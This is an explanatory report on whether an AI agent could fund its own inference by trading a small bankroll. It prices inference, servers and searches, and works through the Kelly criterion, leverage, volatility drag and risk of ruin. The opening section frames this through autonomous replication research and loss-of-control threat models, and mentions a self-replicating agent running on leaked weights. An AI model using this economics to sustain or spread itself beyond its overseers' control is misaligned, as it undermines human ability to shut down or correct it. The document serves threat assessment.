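# Starting capital, risk of ruin and the income a small trading bankroll can yield

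## The question and the quantities that decide it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running code or placing an order on an exchange, with little or no human direction. A company or a hobbyist usually pays for the computing (called inference) each time the model reads or writes text, and for servers and market data. An agent without a sponsor would have to earn that money, and one way to earn it online is to trade stocks, cryptocurrency or other assets with whatever small sum the agent starts with.

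Suppose such an agent has little capital and a real edge, meaning that its trades are profitable on average after trading costs. Can it earn enough each month to pay for continuous inference without first losing all its capital? Professional gamblers have long studied the risk of such a loss. Retirees who live off their investments face nearly the same problem as the agent, because they must pay monthly bills from a portfolio whose value fluctuates. Most of the useful mathematics comes from work on these two groups.

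### Why people ask it

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, described a set of abilities they called autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has it to the extent that it can do four things by itself: make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime; turn money or other resources into more computing power; install its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and supporting software on new machines, and improve them; and notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another. The definition does not require the system to steal its own weights, because METR wanted the threshold to cover models that had already leaked. The researchers were concerned about scale, because copies outside human control could spend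 their earnings on more copies, and an assessor would then have to consider what thousands or millions of them might do with years of running time.

In their experiments, four agents built on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude attempted twelve tasks and completed only the easiest. One task was to set up a Bitcoin wallet, but none required earning money. Those models are long out of date, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still counts autonomously earning or seizing money and computing power among the capabilities that could undermine human control. It cites two agent projects, Conway and Moltbook, as evidence that agents can already earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. According to Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, an agent built from Conway's template monitors its wallet balance, conserves resources when the balance runs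 low and stops when it reaches zero.

Being able to cover its own costs does not make an agent impossible to stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and lists autonomous replication as only one of several abilities that bear on it. The report, published in February 2026, judged that agents could not yet operate alone for long enough to cause a loss of control. It also noted that the length of task they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so that judgement is likely to date quickly. The economic side changes more slowly and can be calculated.

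Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, state the economic side as a condition. An agent funds itself when, over a relevant period such as a day or a week,

expected revenue ≥ inference + outside tools and services + cloud servers + transaction fees + the cost of failures and retries.

An agent that meets this condition reaches the second of four levels in their scheme. It holds and spends its own money but still depends on a particular host, so shutting down the host shuts down the agent, however much money it has. At the third level, the agent can replicate across hosts, which requires additional money.

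Qu and colleagues name trading as one source of revenue, next to freelancing and mass-produced blog posts. They concede that self-funding is hard in the near term, but argue that an agent would only need to profit in one narrow field or during intermittent stretches of operation. Trading is one such field. They also write that the agent would keep reserves to absorb variance and failures, but they don't say how large those reserves should be, which is most of the problem for a small trader.

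*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) tested an earn-or-stop arrangement with real money, though not through trading. It ran six agents on the open internet with a fixed starting balance of $600. No agent earned enough to keep going before the balance ran out, and from 9 May 2026 the researchers kept them running with $15 a day. The first unprompted income came around day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays compiled by one of the agents. The researchers attribute the failure partly to the agents' immature machinery and partly to the internet itself, where barriers such as phone verification and tests for being human leave agents almost no way to earn.

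Trading avoids some of these obstacles. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that cryptocurrency systems let users open accounts and move funds without registration or identification. An agent that trades also doesn't have to find buyers for essays. But trading adds a new kind of risk, because a bad trade loses some of the agent's capital, while an unsold essay loses only the cost of the inference used to write it.

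### Terms

The examples below use a starting sum of $1,000 and, purely for illustration, running costs of $50 a month.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bankroll | The money the agent can trade with and pay its bills from | $1,000 in a wallet |
| Bill | What the agent must pay to keep running | $50 a month for inference, servers and data |
| Edge | Average profit per unit staked, after trading costs | 1,000 trades of $100 each earn $200 in total: an edge of 0.2% |
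| Return | Profit over a period as a share of the bankroll at its start | $1,000 grows to $1,100 in a year: 10% |
| Volatility | The standard deviation of returns over a year, a measure of how far they stray from their average | With an average of 10% and a volatility of 20%, about two years in three land between −10% and +30% |
| Leverage | The size of the agent's positions divided by its bankroll | $3,000 of Bitcoin on a $1,000 bankroll: leverage of 3, so a 10% fall in the price costs 30% of the bankroll |
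| Sharpe ratio | Average yearly return above the interest rate, divided by volatility | A 14% return, 4% interest and 20% volatility: 0.5 |
| Drawdown | The fall of the bankroll from its highest point so far | From $1,200 down to $900: 25% |
| Ruin | The bankroll reaches zero, or falls too low to place the smallest allowed trade or pay the next bill | $40 left and $50 due |
| Runway | How long the bankroll would pay the bill if trading earned nothing | $1,000 at $50 a month: 20 months |

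The return on a bankroll depends on the total amount staked as well as the edge. The agent in the example had an edge of only 0.2%, but it staked $100,000 over its thousand trades, a hundred times its bankroll, and so made a return of 20%. A large edge on a trade that comes up twice a year may return less.

If the agent can borrow at the interest rate, leverage multiplies the return above interest and the volatility by the same factor, so the Sharpe ratio does not change. This makes the ratio a fair measure of skill, since an agent cannot raise it by betting bigger. The ratio alone does not determine income, which also depends on the size of the stake.

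Ruin here includes being unable to pay a bill, whereas in most gambling problems it means only reaching zero. An agent with $40 is ruined when a $50 bill comes due.

### Percentages and dollars

Traders report results in percentages, but inference providers charge in dollars. A return of 50% a year would be outstanding for a professional fund, but on $1,000 it is $500 a year, or about $42 a month, which does not cover the illustrative $50 monthly bill for inference. The same return on $100,000 yields about $4,170 a month, as does a 5% return on $1 million.

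If the 50% is a compound annual return, even $42 a month is a little too high. The return is then about 3.4% a month, and the agent reaches 50% only by leaving each month's profit in the account. An agent that withdraws its profit every month to pay for inference gets about $34 a month.

The annual return needed to cover a bill is the yearly bill divided by the bankroll. Covering $50 a month from $1,000 takes a return of 60% a year. The $15 daily allowance that Masumori and colleagues paid comes to $5,475 a year, which would require an annual return of almost 550% on $1,000, or nearly $11,000 of capital at a 50% return. These figures leave out risk, because they assume the trader earns the average return every month.

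### Why a profit on average is not enough

Qu and colleagues' condition concerns expected revenue. That may be a reasonable test for a freelancer, because a bad month doesn't reduce what they can earn the next month. But a trader pays a fixed bill from fluctuating profits, and each loss shrinks the bankroll that produces the next month's income.

If the agent with $1,000 and a $50 monthly bill earns an average return of 5% a month, its expected revenue is $50, which exactly meets the condition. A 10% loss in the first month would leave it with $900, and paying the bill would reduce that to $850. An average return the next month would then be $42.50, which is $7.50 less than the bill. Even if every later month were exactly average, this shortfall would grow by 5% a month, and the agent would fail to pay its bill 39 months after the loss.

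A loss of that size is not unusual. Ignoring interest, a Sharpe ratio of 2 and an average return of 60% a year imply an annual volatility of 30%, or about 8.7% a month. If returns are normally distributed, a monthly loss of 10% or more happens about once every two years.

Good luck compounds in the same way. If the agent had gained 20% in the first month, it would have had $1,150 after paying the bill, and an average month would then have earned $57.50, more than it needed. The break-even bankroll in this example is $1,000, the yearly bill of $600 divided by the yearly return of 60%. Once the bankroll rises above or falls below that level, it tends to keep moving in the same direction. An agent that starts with exactly $1,000 meets the condition for self-funding but still has a serious chance of ruin. An agent's chance of ruin depends on the volatility of its returns and on how far above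 break-even it starts.

### The agent with $1,000

The running example is an agent with a bankroll of $1,000 and an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5, 1, 2 or 3. A ratio of 0.5 is close to what broad stock indices have delivered over the long run. A ratio of 3, kept up for years, is rare even among professional funds. To convert these ratios into dollar amounts, the example assumes for now that the agent trades at a volatility of 20% a year and that its returns follow a bell curve. Profits and losses here are relative to the interest the same money would have earned.

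| Sharpe ratio | Average profit per year | Average profit per month | Chance of a losing month | Chance of a losing year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $100 | $8 | 44% | 31% |
| 1 | $200 | $17 | 39% | 16% |
| 2 | $400 | $33 | 28% | 2% |
| 3 | $600 | $50 | 19% | 0.1% |

The standard deviation of a single month's result is about $58 in every row, larger than the average monthly profit even at a Sharpe ratio of 3. The better agents' skill shows clearly over a year, but the bill comes monthly, and luck is still a large part of one month's result. Extreme losses are also more common in real markets than under a bell curve, so the table, if anything, understates the chances of a bad outcome. Doubling the agent's volatility to 40% would double the swings along with each average profit, and past a certain size larger bets slow the bankroll's growth.

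All four Sharpe ratios are assumptions. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review of the field, describes designs for trading agents as running ahead of the evidence that they have an edge. It also warns that if an agent revises its strategy in the light of its results and its developers then score it on those same results, they are testing it on its training data. *Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a trading agent's decisions earn back their costs. In its analysis, the amount of capital matters only because it amplifies or degrades the value of the agent's timing. That fits the arithmetic above, in which capital multiplies an edge but cannot replace one. Assuming an edge lets us ask how much a small bankroll can earn from it, and if the answer is discouraging even at a Sharpe ratio of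 3, the quality of the evidence hardly matters.

To assess an agent, an analyst first works out its monthly bill and then chooses a bet size. The usual yardstick is the Kelly fraction, the share of the bankroll to stake for the fastest long-run growth. The analyst calculates the chance of ruin without the bill, then adds the bill and finds how much capital the agent needs to keep running. The next steps are to correct that result for the fees and minimum order sizes that burden small accounts, and to compare it with the records of agents that have traded real money. The last step is to test how much the answer changes if the agent can cut its bill, put off withdrawals or share capital with other agents.

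## Pricing the agent's monthly bill

Most of a trading agent's bill is for inference, and the amount depends mainly on how often the agent makes a decision. Providers price inference per million tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Servers, market data and paid tools cost extra.

Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies, give a formula for the inference part:

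annual API cost = D × N × C_req

An API is the interface through which a program sends requests to a model. D is the number of days the agent runs each year, N is the number of requests it sends per day, and C_req is the average cost of a request. D is 365 for an agent that trades cryptocurrency, because those markets never close, and about 252 for one that trades US stocks. Replacing D with 30 gives the monthly bill for a cryptocurrency trader, and all the monthly figures below use that value. N may be larger than the number of decisions, because an agent that looks up prices or news before deciding sends several requests each time.

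### The cost of one request

Providers charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads, and less for text it has read recently. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of language models that build other agents, calculates the cost of its runs as

cost = (uncached input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

Many models reason at length before they answer. Providers bill that reasoning as output, even when the customer never sees it.

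Cached input is text that the provider has already processed and stored, such as the agent's standing instructions. The provider may charge extra to store it, so *Beyond a Better Score* (2026), which prices agents that develop machine-learning models, adds a fourth term for text written to the cache.

*LiveOption* (2026) tested eight models on option trading and recorded averages of roughly 4,600 to 20,300 input tokens per call, depending on the scenario. Output length depended heavily on the model. When betting on company earnings, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote about 7,000 tokens per call and GPT-OSS-120B about 1,400. A model with a low price per token can therefore still be expensive if it writes five times as much.

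A call with 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens is therefore a reasonable example. The table shows its cost for three models at autumn 2026 list prices, without caching.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | One call | A call every 15 minutes, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $0.16 | $461 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $0.0027 | $8 |
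| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.002 | $6 |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, which describes its most capable generally available model for technical work. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run. Its prices, which Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, double at peak times. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page from early September lists peak times as seven hours a day from Monday to Friday. If those hours still apply, an agent that runs around the clock pays about 21% more than the off-peak rate, or $9 a month in the example.

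Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's model for simple, high-volume tasks, is cheaper here than the open-weight model. But Anthropic's *Pricing* page shows that a request with more than 100,000 input tokens, including cached tokens, costs five times as much per token. An agent that keeps adding its trading history to the prompt could cross that threshold even if it makes no more decisions than before.

Caching helps most when requests come close together. If 8,000 of the 10,000 input tokens in the example are already in the cache, a call to Fable 5.2 costs about $0.10 instead of $0.16, and most of the remaining cost is for output. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the ordinary input price to store text for five minutes, or 2 times the ordinary price to store it for an hour. The five-minute cache expires between decisions 15 minutes apart, but it still helps when one decision takes several requests. An agent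 that decides every four hours starts each time with an empty cache.

### Prices change in both directions

Inference has tended to get cheaper, but an agent can't count on prices falling every month. In August 2026 DeepSeek announced a price rise for its V4 models. *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* (Moon, 2026) put the rise at about fourfold. In September DeepSeek launched V4.1 Flash at $0.15 for input, below the $0.22 off-peak rate of the model it replaced.

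Other companies also host open-weight models and set their own prices, which can change even faster. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026) tracks prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. It lists six price changes for V4.1 Flash between 17 and 26 November, with input ranging from $0.02 to $0.15 and output from $0.108 to $0.60. Over that period, the monthly cost of the example in the table would have varied between about $1.20 and $7.80. An agent with $1,000 could ignore a difference of a few dollars. A 20% change in the price of Fable 5.2 would matter much more, because it would shift the same bill by $92.

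### What real trading decisions cost

A single call of 12,000 tokens is only an assumption about what a decision involves. In June 2026, DX Research Group, which runs large fleets of trading agents, measured the cost of decisions drawn from live trading (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*). It replayed 416 situations that its agents had met over seven days to several models, giving each model the same information. The whole set cost $203.61 with Claude Fable 5 and $8.25 with Alibaba's qwen3.7-plus, which most of the group's agents use.

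The researchers scored each choice by its regret, meaning how far it fell short of the best result attainable in that situation. Average regret for the three models they compared lay between 2.63% and 2.64%. These differences were far too small to distinguish from chance, so paying 25 times as much for a model did not measurably reduce regret.

That is weaker evidence for choosing the cheap model than it looks. In a variant of the test that forced the models to take a position, their picks ranked no better than random ones. If no model has any skill at a task, a tie between them doesn't show what a better model would be worth on a task where skill is possible. The running example assumes that the agent has a real edge. The agent would have to pay the frontier price only if that edge depended on analysis that a cheap model couldn't do.

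Dividing by 416 gives about $0.02 per situation for qwen3.7-plus and $0.49 for Fable 5. The group's agents have run on schedules from about every five minutes to every four hours, which would produce these monthly costs:

| One decision every | Decisions per month | qwen3.7-plus | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8,640 | $171 | $4,229 |
| 15 minutes | 2,880 | $57 | $1,410 |
| 1 hour | 720 | $14 | $352 |
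| 4 hours | 180 | $4 | $88 |

Over this range, the agent's schedule affects the bill more than its model does. Deciding every five minutes instead of every four hours multiplies the cost by 48, while switching from qwen3.7-plus to Fable 5 multiplies it by about 25. Fable 5 deciding every four hours therefore costs about half as much as qwen3.7-plus deciding every five minutes.

These sums cover only inference, not servers, market data or the cost of building the agent. They also come from a replay, in which the information was fixed in advance. The group's live agents can call ten tools during a decision, and each result is added to the model's input, so a live decision may well cost more. Providers bill for tokens whether or not a tool call succeeds, and in one of the group's tests, Barton and colleagues found that 14.9% of tool calls had failed although the system reported them as successful.

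The Fable 5 column is already out of date. In June, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed that model at $10 for input, $50 for output and $1 for cached input. Fable 5.2's rates are all at least a fifth lower, so the same number of tokens would now cost at most $0.39 per decision, or about $1,130 a month at one decision every 15 minutes. The $0.39 is still almost two and a half times the $0.16 in the earlier example, which suggests that a typical situation in the replay took more than one call or a much longer one.

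### Why token use is hard to predict

An estimate that multiplies an assumed token count by a list price can be wrong by a large factor. *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026) summarises a study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab in which the same agent cost up to 30 times as much on one run of a task as on another. The agents predicted their own token use poorly and consistently underestimated it. Human judgements of a task's difficulty were also a poor guide to token use.

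Most of the cost came from input, because an agent rereads everything so far before each step. Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and each step adds 2,000 tokens of results. Over five steps it reads 5,000 + 7,000 + 9,000 + 11,000 + 13,000 = 45,000 tokens. Over 20 steps it reads 480,000. Four times as many steps take almost 11 times as much input, which costs $3.84 instead of $0.36 at Fable 5.2's uncached price. The number of steps depends on what the agent finds along the way, so nobody knows the cost until the work is done.

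Caching removes much of this growth. If the provider charges the five-minute storage rate for new text and the cached rate each time the agent rereads it, input for the 20 steps costs about $0.52, compared with $0.14 for five. DeepSeek (2026) still notes that charges for cached text often make up a large share of what agents cost, because they reread so much of it.

The Stanford study covered coding, where an agent can explore a problem without a fixed limit. A trading agent that receives a fixed summary of the market and must answer in one call has less room to vary in cost. It also makes many decisions, and random differences in their costs mostly cancel out. Even if the standard deviation of the cost per decision were twice its average, the total for 2,880 independent decisions would have a standard deviation of less than 4% of its average.

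Errors that affect every decision don't cancel out. A prompt twice as long as planned doubles the input cost of every call. The number of decisions can also change. Some of DX's agents set triggers to run when the market meets a condition they have chosen. Such an agent will probably have its largest bills in turbulent months, when its bankroll also fluctuates most.

The best estimate comes from running the agent for a week or two and counting the tokens it uses. Dollar amounts in an agent's own logs are less reliable. *AppSci-Bench* recalculated its costs from token counts because the logged amounts sometimes left out calls.

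### Renting a GPU instead

An agent could also rent graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run these models, and host an open-weight model itself. It would then pay by the hour, regardless of how many tokens it used.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters. It uses only 8 billion of them to process each input token and 16 billion for each output token, which reduces the computation, but the server still has to hold all of them in memory. At one byte per parameter, they take up 552 gigabytes, which calls for a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. Rental prices vary by provider and change often. Assuming $3 per GPU per hour, the server costs $24 an hour, or $17,280 a month.

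Renting beats paying per token once

decisions per month > monthly rent ÷ cost per decision at API prices

At 12,000 tokens per call and DeepSeek's prices averaged over peak and off-peak hours, a decision costs about $0.0033. Renting a server would then break even at about 5.3 million decisions a month, or 1,800 agents each making one decision every 15 minutes. The server would have to process about 20,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens per second continuously. At half the rent, breaking even would still take 900 agents. A single agent deciding every 15 minutes would use about 0.05% of the rented capacity.

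A smaller model might fit on one GPU, but at the same assumed rate, that GPU would cost $2,160 a month, more than Fable 5.2 costs at one decision every 15 minutes. A lone agent with $1,000 should therefore buy inference by the token from a provider that spreads the cost of its servers over many customers.

An agent may not always be able to pay for its own model by the token. A self-replicating agent of the kind METR described runs on leaked weights that no provider sells, so it must pay for whole GPUs. It could buy cheap tokens from another model to make its trading decisions, but it would then depend on the quality of that model's decisions.

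### Servers, data and tools

The remaining costs are small for an agent billed by the token, but they still matter on a bankroll of $1,000. The program that calls the model and sends the orders needs little computing power, so the bills below allow $6 a month for a basic rented server. Anthropic also offers to host the agent for $0.08 per active hour. If each decision takes a minute, hosting 2,880 decisions takes 48 hours and costs $3.84. Hosting an agent that stays active all month would cost $57.60.

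Information can cost more than running the model. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, so one search per decision costs $28.80 a month at one decision every 15 minutes, about half as much as qwen3.7-plus costs on the same schedule. Cryptocurrency exchanges generally publish their prices for free, so the bills below include nothing for market data. A paid feed, which many stock traders need, would add to the bill. The bills also exclude exchange fees and other trading costs, because the edge is already measured after them.

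### Three reference bills

Three bills cover the relevant range for the agent with $1,000. The low and middle bills are based on the measured cost of qwen3.7-plus, and the high bill is based on what Fable 5's decisions would cost at Fable 5.2's prices.

| Bill | What the agent does | Inference | Server and searches | Rounded monthly bill | Yearly bill | Runway on $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
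| Low | Cheap model, one decision an hour, no searches | $14 | $6 | $20 | $240 | 50 months |
| Middle | Cheap model, one decision every 15 minutes, one search each | $57 | $35 | $100 | $1,200 | 10 months |
| High | Frontier model, one decision every 15 minutes, one search each | $1,130 | $35 | $1,200 | $14,400 | 25 days |

Rounding adds $8 a month to the middle bill and $35 to the high one, which would cover some failed calls but not a doubling of token use. The low bill would also pay for a decision every 15 minutes if each decision took only one short call to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Haiku 5.5.

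To cover these bills from average profit, an agent with $1,000 would need a return of 24%, 120% or 1,440% a year. At the 20% volatility assumed so far, an agent with a Sharpe ratio of 1 earns $17 a month, just short of the low bill. Agents with ratios of 2 and 3 cover it with $13 and $30 to spare. None of the four agents comes close to covering the middle bill. Even with a Sharpe ratio of 3, an agent would have to double the size of its bets, raising its volatility to 40%, to average $100 a month.

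## Choosing how much to stake

An agent with a Sharpe ratio of 3 could cover the middle bill by doubling its bets. But above a certain size, larger bets slow the bankroll's growth, and above a second, higher size, the bankroll shrinks over time even though every bet is favourable. Both sizes are easiest to calculate for a biased coin, and the method also works for trading.

### All or almost nothing

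Suppose a coin lands heads 53% of the time and a bet on heads pays even money, so a $1 stake either wins $1 or loses $1. The edge is 0.53 − 0.47, or 6%. An agent that wanted the highest possible average wealth would stake everything on every toss, since each dollar staked earns six cents on average. If it started with $1,000, its average wealth after ten tosses would be $1,791, but it would have a 0.17% chance of holding $1,024,000 and a 99.83% chance of holding nothing, because a single loss would take the whole bankroll.

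*The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) shows that a gambler who stakes everything on every toss, with probability p of winning each one, is ruined within n tosses with probability 1 − pⁿ, which approaches certainty as n grows. Thorp, the mathematician who invented card counting in blackjack and later ran a hedge fund, used the chapter's methods in both.

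Very small stakes carry little risk but grow the bankroll slowly. If the smallest allowed bet is $1, an agent that never stakes more has practically no chance of losing its $1,000. But it earns only six cents a toss on average, so it needs about 16,700 tosses to double its money. Its winnings never compound, because the stake stays at $1 however large the bankroll becomes.

### Kelly's rule for a coin

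A gambler can avoid both problems by staking a fixed share of the current bankroll, so that the stake falls after a loss and rises after a win. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) works out the best share. Kelly was studying how much a noisy communication line is worth to a gambler who uses it to hear the results of games before the betting closes.

Let f be the share staked, p the chance of winning and q = 1 − p the chance of losing. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses, in any order,

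bankroll = starting bankroll × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Over many bets the proportion of wins approaches p, so the average growth per bet approaches

g(f) = p log(1 + f) + q log(1 − f)

where log is the natural logarithm. Growth is fastest where the derivative is zero:

p/(1 + f) − q/(1 − f) = 0

p(1 − f) = q(1 + f)

f = p − q

The second derivative is negative for every f, so this is the only maximum. For an even-money bet, the Kelly fraction equals the edge.

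An agent should therefore stake 6% of its bankroll on the 53% coin. It would bet $60 of its $1,000 on the first toss, then $63.60 after a win or $56.40 after a loss. Its bankroll grows by about 0.18% per bet and doubles in about 385 bets. Thorp calculates that growth falls to zero at a stake of just under 12%. The table shows what happens to $1,000 over 1,000 tosses.

| Share staked | Growth per bet | Median bankroll | Average bankroll |
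|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.055% | $1,733 | $1,822 |
| 3% | 0.135% | $3,859 | $6,040 |
| 6% | 0.180% | $6,056 | $36,400 |
| 12% | −0.002% | $983 | $1.3 million |
| 20% | −0.825% | $0.26 | $152 million |

The median is the result of exactly 530 wins and 470 losses. An agent that stakes 20% would usually lose almost everything, although its average result is $152 million, because a few extremely lucky runs account for nearly all of that average. Stakes between 6% and 12% still make money, but a smaller stake would produce the same growth with smaller swings. For example, a 9% stake produces the same growth as a 3% stake, with swings three times as large.

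### What Kelly's rule achieves

Kelly chose the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them, and not because of any view about how much people value money. He showed that a gambler who stakes the Kelly fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. He left open whether a gambler could do better by varying the fraction.

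The statistician Breiman settled that question in 1961 in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*. His theorems cover any strategy, including those that change the stake based on earlier results. Over time, a bankroll staked by Kelly's rule grows without limit relative to one staked by any strategy that does not approach Kelly's. Kelly's rule also reaches distant targets about as quickly as possible. On average, it needs at most a fixed number of bets more than any other strategy, however distant the target.

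Thorp adds that the bankroll's eventual course depends on the sign of g(f). If g(f) is positive, the bankroll eventually passes any amount and stays above it. If g(f) is negative, the bankroll dwindles towards zero, and if g(f) is zero, it swings ever more widely without settling. All these results assume an endless sequence of bets, and an agent with a bill due next month may not survive long enough to benefit from long-run growth.

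### Uneven odds

Few trades pay even money. If a win pays b dollars for each dollar staked, the growth per bet is p log(1 + bf) + q log(1 − f), and the same method gives

f = (bp − q)/b

The Kelly fraction is the edge divided by the odds. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, the finance professor Ziemba (2016) compares bets that all have an edge of 14%. For a bet with a 57% chance of winning at even money, the Kelly stake is 14% of the bankroll. It falls to 2.8% for a bet with a 19% chance of winning at odds of 5 to 1. Long shots need smaller stakes because they lose more often, and the bankroll has to last until one wins.

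A losing trade usually costs only part of the position. If each dollar of the position gains b with probability p and loses a with probability q, the edge is bp − aq and

f = edge/(ab)

Take a trade that gains 2% with a probability of 55% and otherwise loses 2%. Its edge is 0.2%, and f = 0.002/0.0004 = 5, so the agent should borrow to hold a position worth five times its bankroll. It then gains or loses 10% of the bankroll on each trade, which is the stake Kelly's rule recommends for a coin that lands heads 55% of the time.

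### Volatility drag

A trader who gains 50% and then loses 50% has an average return of zero, but $1,000 becomes $1,500 and then $750. The result is the same if the loss comes first. The gap between average return and compound growth is called volatility drag.

Smaller swings cost much less. A 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves $990, so the trader is down 1% instead of 25%. Swings five times as large cost 25 times as much, because drag depends on the variance, which is the square of the volatility. For small moves, a good approximation is

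growth = average return − variance/2

At the 20% volatility assumed in the running example, the variance is 0.04 and drag reduces growth by 2 percentage points a year. An agent with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has an average return of 10% above interest, so its bankroll grows at 8%. If it makes its bets 2.5 times as large, its volatility rises to 50%, its average return to 25% and its drag to 12.5%, leaving growth of 12.5%. At 80% volatility, growth falls back to 8%, because drag takes 32 points off an average return of 40%, and at 100% volatility the bankroll doesn't grow.

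### Leverage for continuous trading

The same approximation gives the best leverage for an agent that adjusts its positions all the time. Suppose that a strategy without leverage has an average return of m above the interest rate and a volatility of s. With a position f times its bankroll, the agent has an average return of fm and a volatility of fs, so

growth above interest = fm − f²s²/2

The derivative, m − fs², is zero when

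f = m/s²

The Kelly fraction for continuous trading is the average return, m, minus the interest rate, divided by the variance of the returns. Here m must be the ordinary average, because compound growth already includes the drag from volatility and using it would subtract that drag twice.

Substituting this leverage into the growth formula gives m²/2s². Since the Sharpe ratio S is m/s, the fastest possible growth is S²/2. Fractional Kelly means staking a fixed part k of the Kelly fraction. The agent's growth is then

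S²(k − k²/2)

with an average return of kS² and a volatility of kS. The table shows growth above interest for the four Sharpe ratios, with the median value of $1,000 after one year in brackets. Growth is continuously compounded, so 50% a year turns $1,000 into $1,649, not $1,500.

| Sharpe ratio | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5% ($1,056) | 9.4% ($1,098) | 12.5% ($1,133) | 0% ($1,000) |
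| 1 | 21.9% ($1,245) | 37.5% ($1,455) | 50% ($1,649) | 0% ($1,000) |
| 2 | 87.5% ($2,399) | 150% ($4,482) | 200% ($7,389) | 0% ($1,000) |
| 3 | 197% ($7,162) | 338% ($29,224) | 450% ($90,017) | 0% ($1,000) |

An agent that could bet on the 53% coin once a day would have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.15. At full Kelly, the table's formula then gives growth of about 66% a year, which doubles the money in a little over a year, consistent with 385 daily bets.

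The running example's 20% volatility is cautious. It corresponds to k = 0.4 for the agent with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, but only k = 0.07 for the agent with a ratio of 3. At half Kelly, the four agents would earn average profits of about $10, $42, $167 and $375 a month on $1,000. On average, a ratio of 1 would cover the low bill and a ratio of 2 the middle bill. Even at full Kelly, the agent with a ratio of 3 would average only $750 a month, which is less than the high bill of $1,200. These figures don't include the growth an agent gives up when it withdraws money to pay its bill.

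### Where the formula breaks down

The returns in the bottom rows of the table are hard to believe, partly because they require so much leverage. Thorp's derivation assumes that prices move without sudden jumps and that the trader can adjust positions continuously at no cost. Under those conditions, the trader can shrink a losing position quickly enough to avoid losing everything. If prices jump, the trader has no time to do this. With leverage of f, a loss of 1/f on the position wipes out the bankroll. The next table applies this to a strategy with 20% volatility before leverage.

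| Sharpe ratio | Leverage at full Kelly | Sudden loss that wipes out the bankroll | The same at half Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 40% | 80% |
| 1 | 5 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 10 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 15 | 6.7% | 13% |

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell almost 23%. Thorp calculates that a 23% fall would raise an investor's leverage from 2 to 2.85 before the investor could sell anything. An investor with leverage of 5 would have lost the entire bankroll and owed money to the lender.

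The formula also assumes that each return is independent of earlier ones. If losses tend to follow losses, volatility over a year is higher than daily returns suggest, and the calculated stake is too large. A similar problem arises when several positions held at once move together. For two 53% coins tossed independently at the same time, Thorp's formulas give a stake of almost 6% on each. If the coins always land the same way, the right stake is 3% on each, because they amount to a single bet. An agent holding five cryptocurrencies that rise and fall together should likewise size them as one position.

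Borrowing costs reduce the best leverage further. Thorp estimates an average return of 11% and a volatility of 15% for the S&P 500, a broader index of large American companies, with interest at 6%. The best leverage is 2.2 for an investor who can borrow at that rate and 1.3 for one who must pay 8%.

### Overestimating the edge

Unlike a gambler who can count the cards or test the coin, a trader has to estimate the average return from past results. Suppose an agent estimates its average return above interest at twice the true figure and stakes full Kelly on that estimate. Its leverage is 2m/s² instead of m/s², so it is really trading at k = 2. Its growth is zero, whatever its Sharpe ratio, because drag cancels its entire average profit.

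If the agent's estimate of its average return is three times too high, it trades at k = 3 and its growth is −1.5S². With a true Sharpe ratio of 1, the median agent's $1,000 would shrink to $223 within a year, even though the strategy is profitable on average. Underestimating does far less harm. If the agent's estimate is half the true figure, it trades at k = 0.5 and still gets three-quarters of the fastest possible growth.

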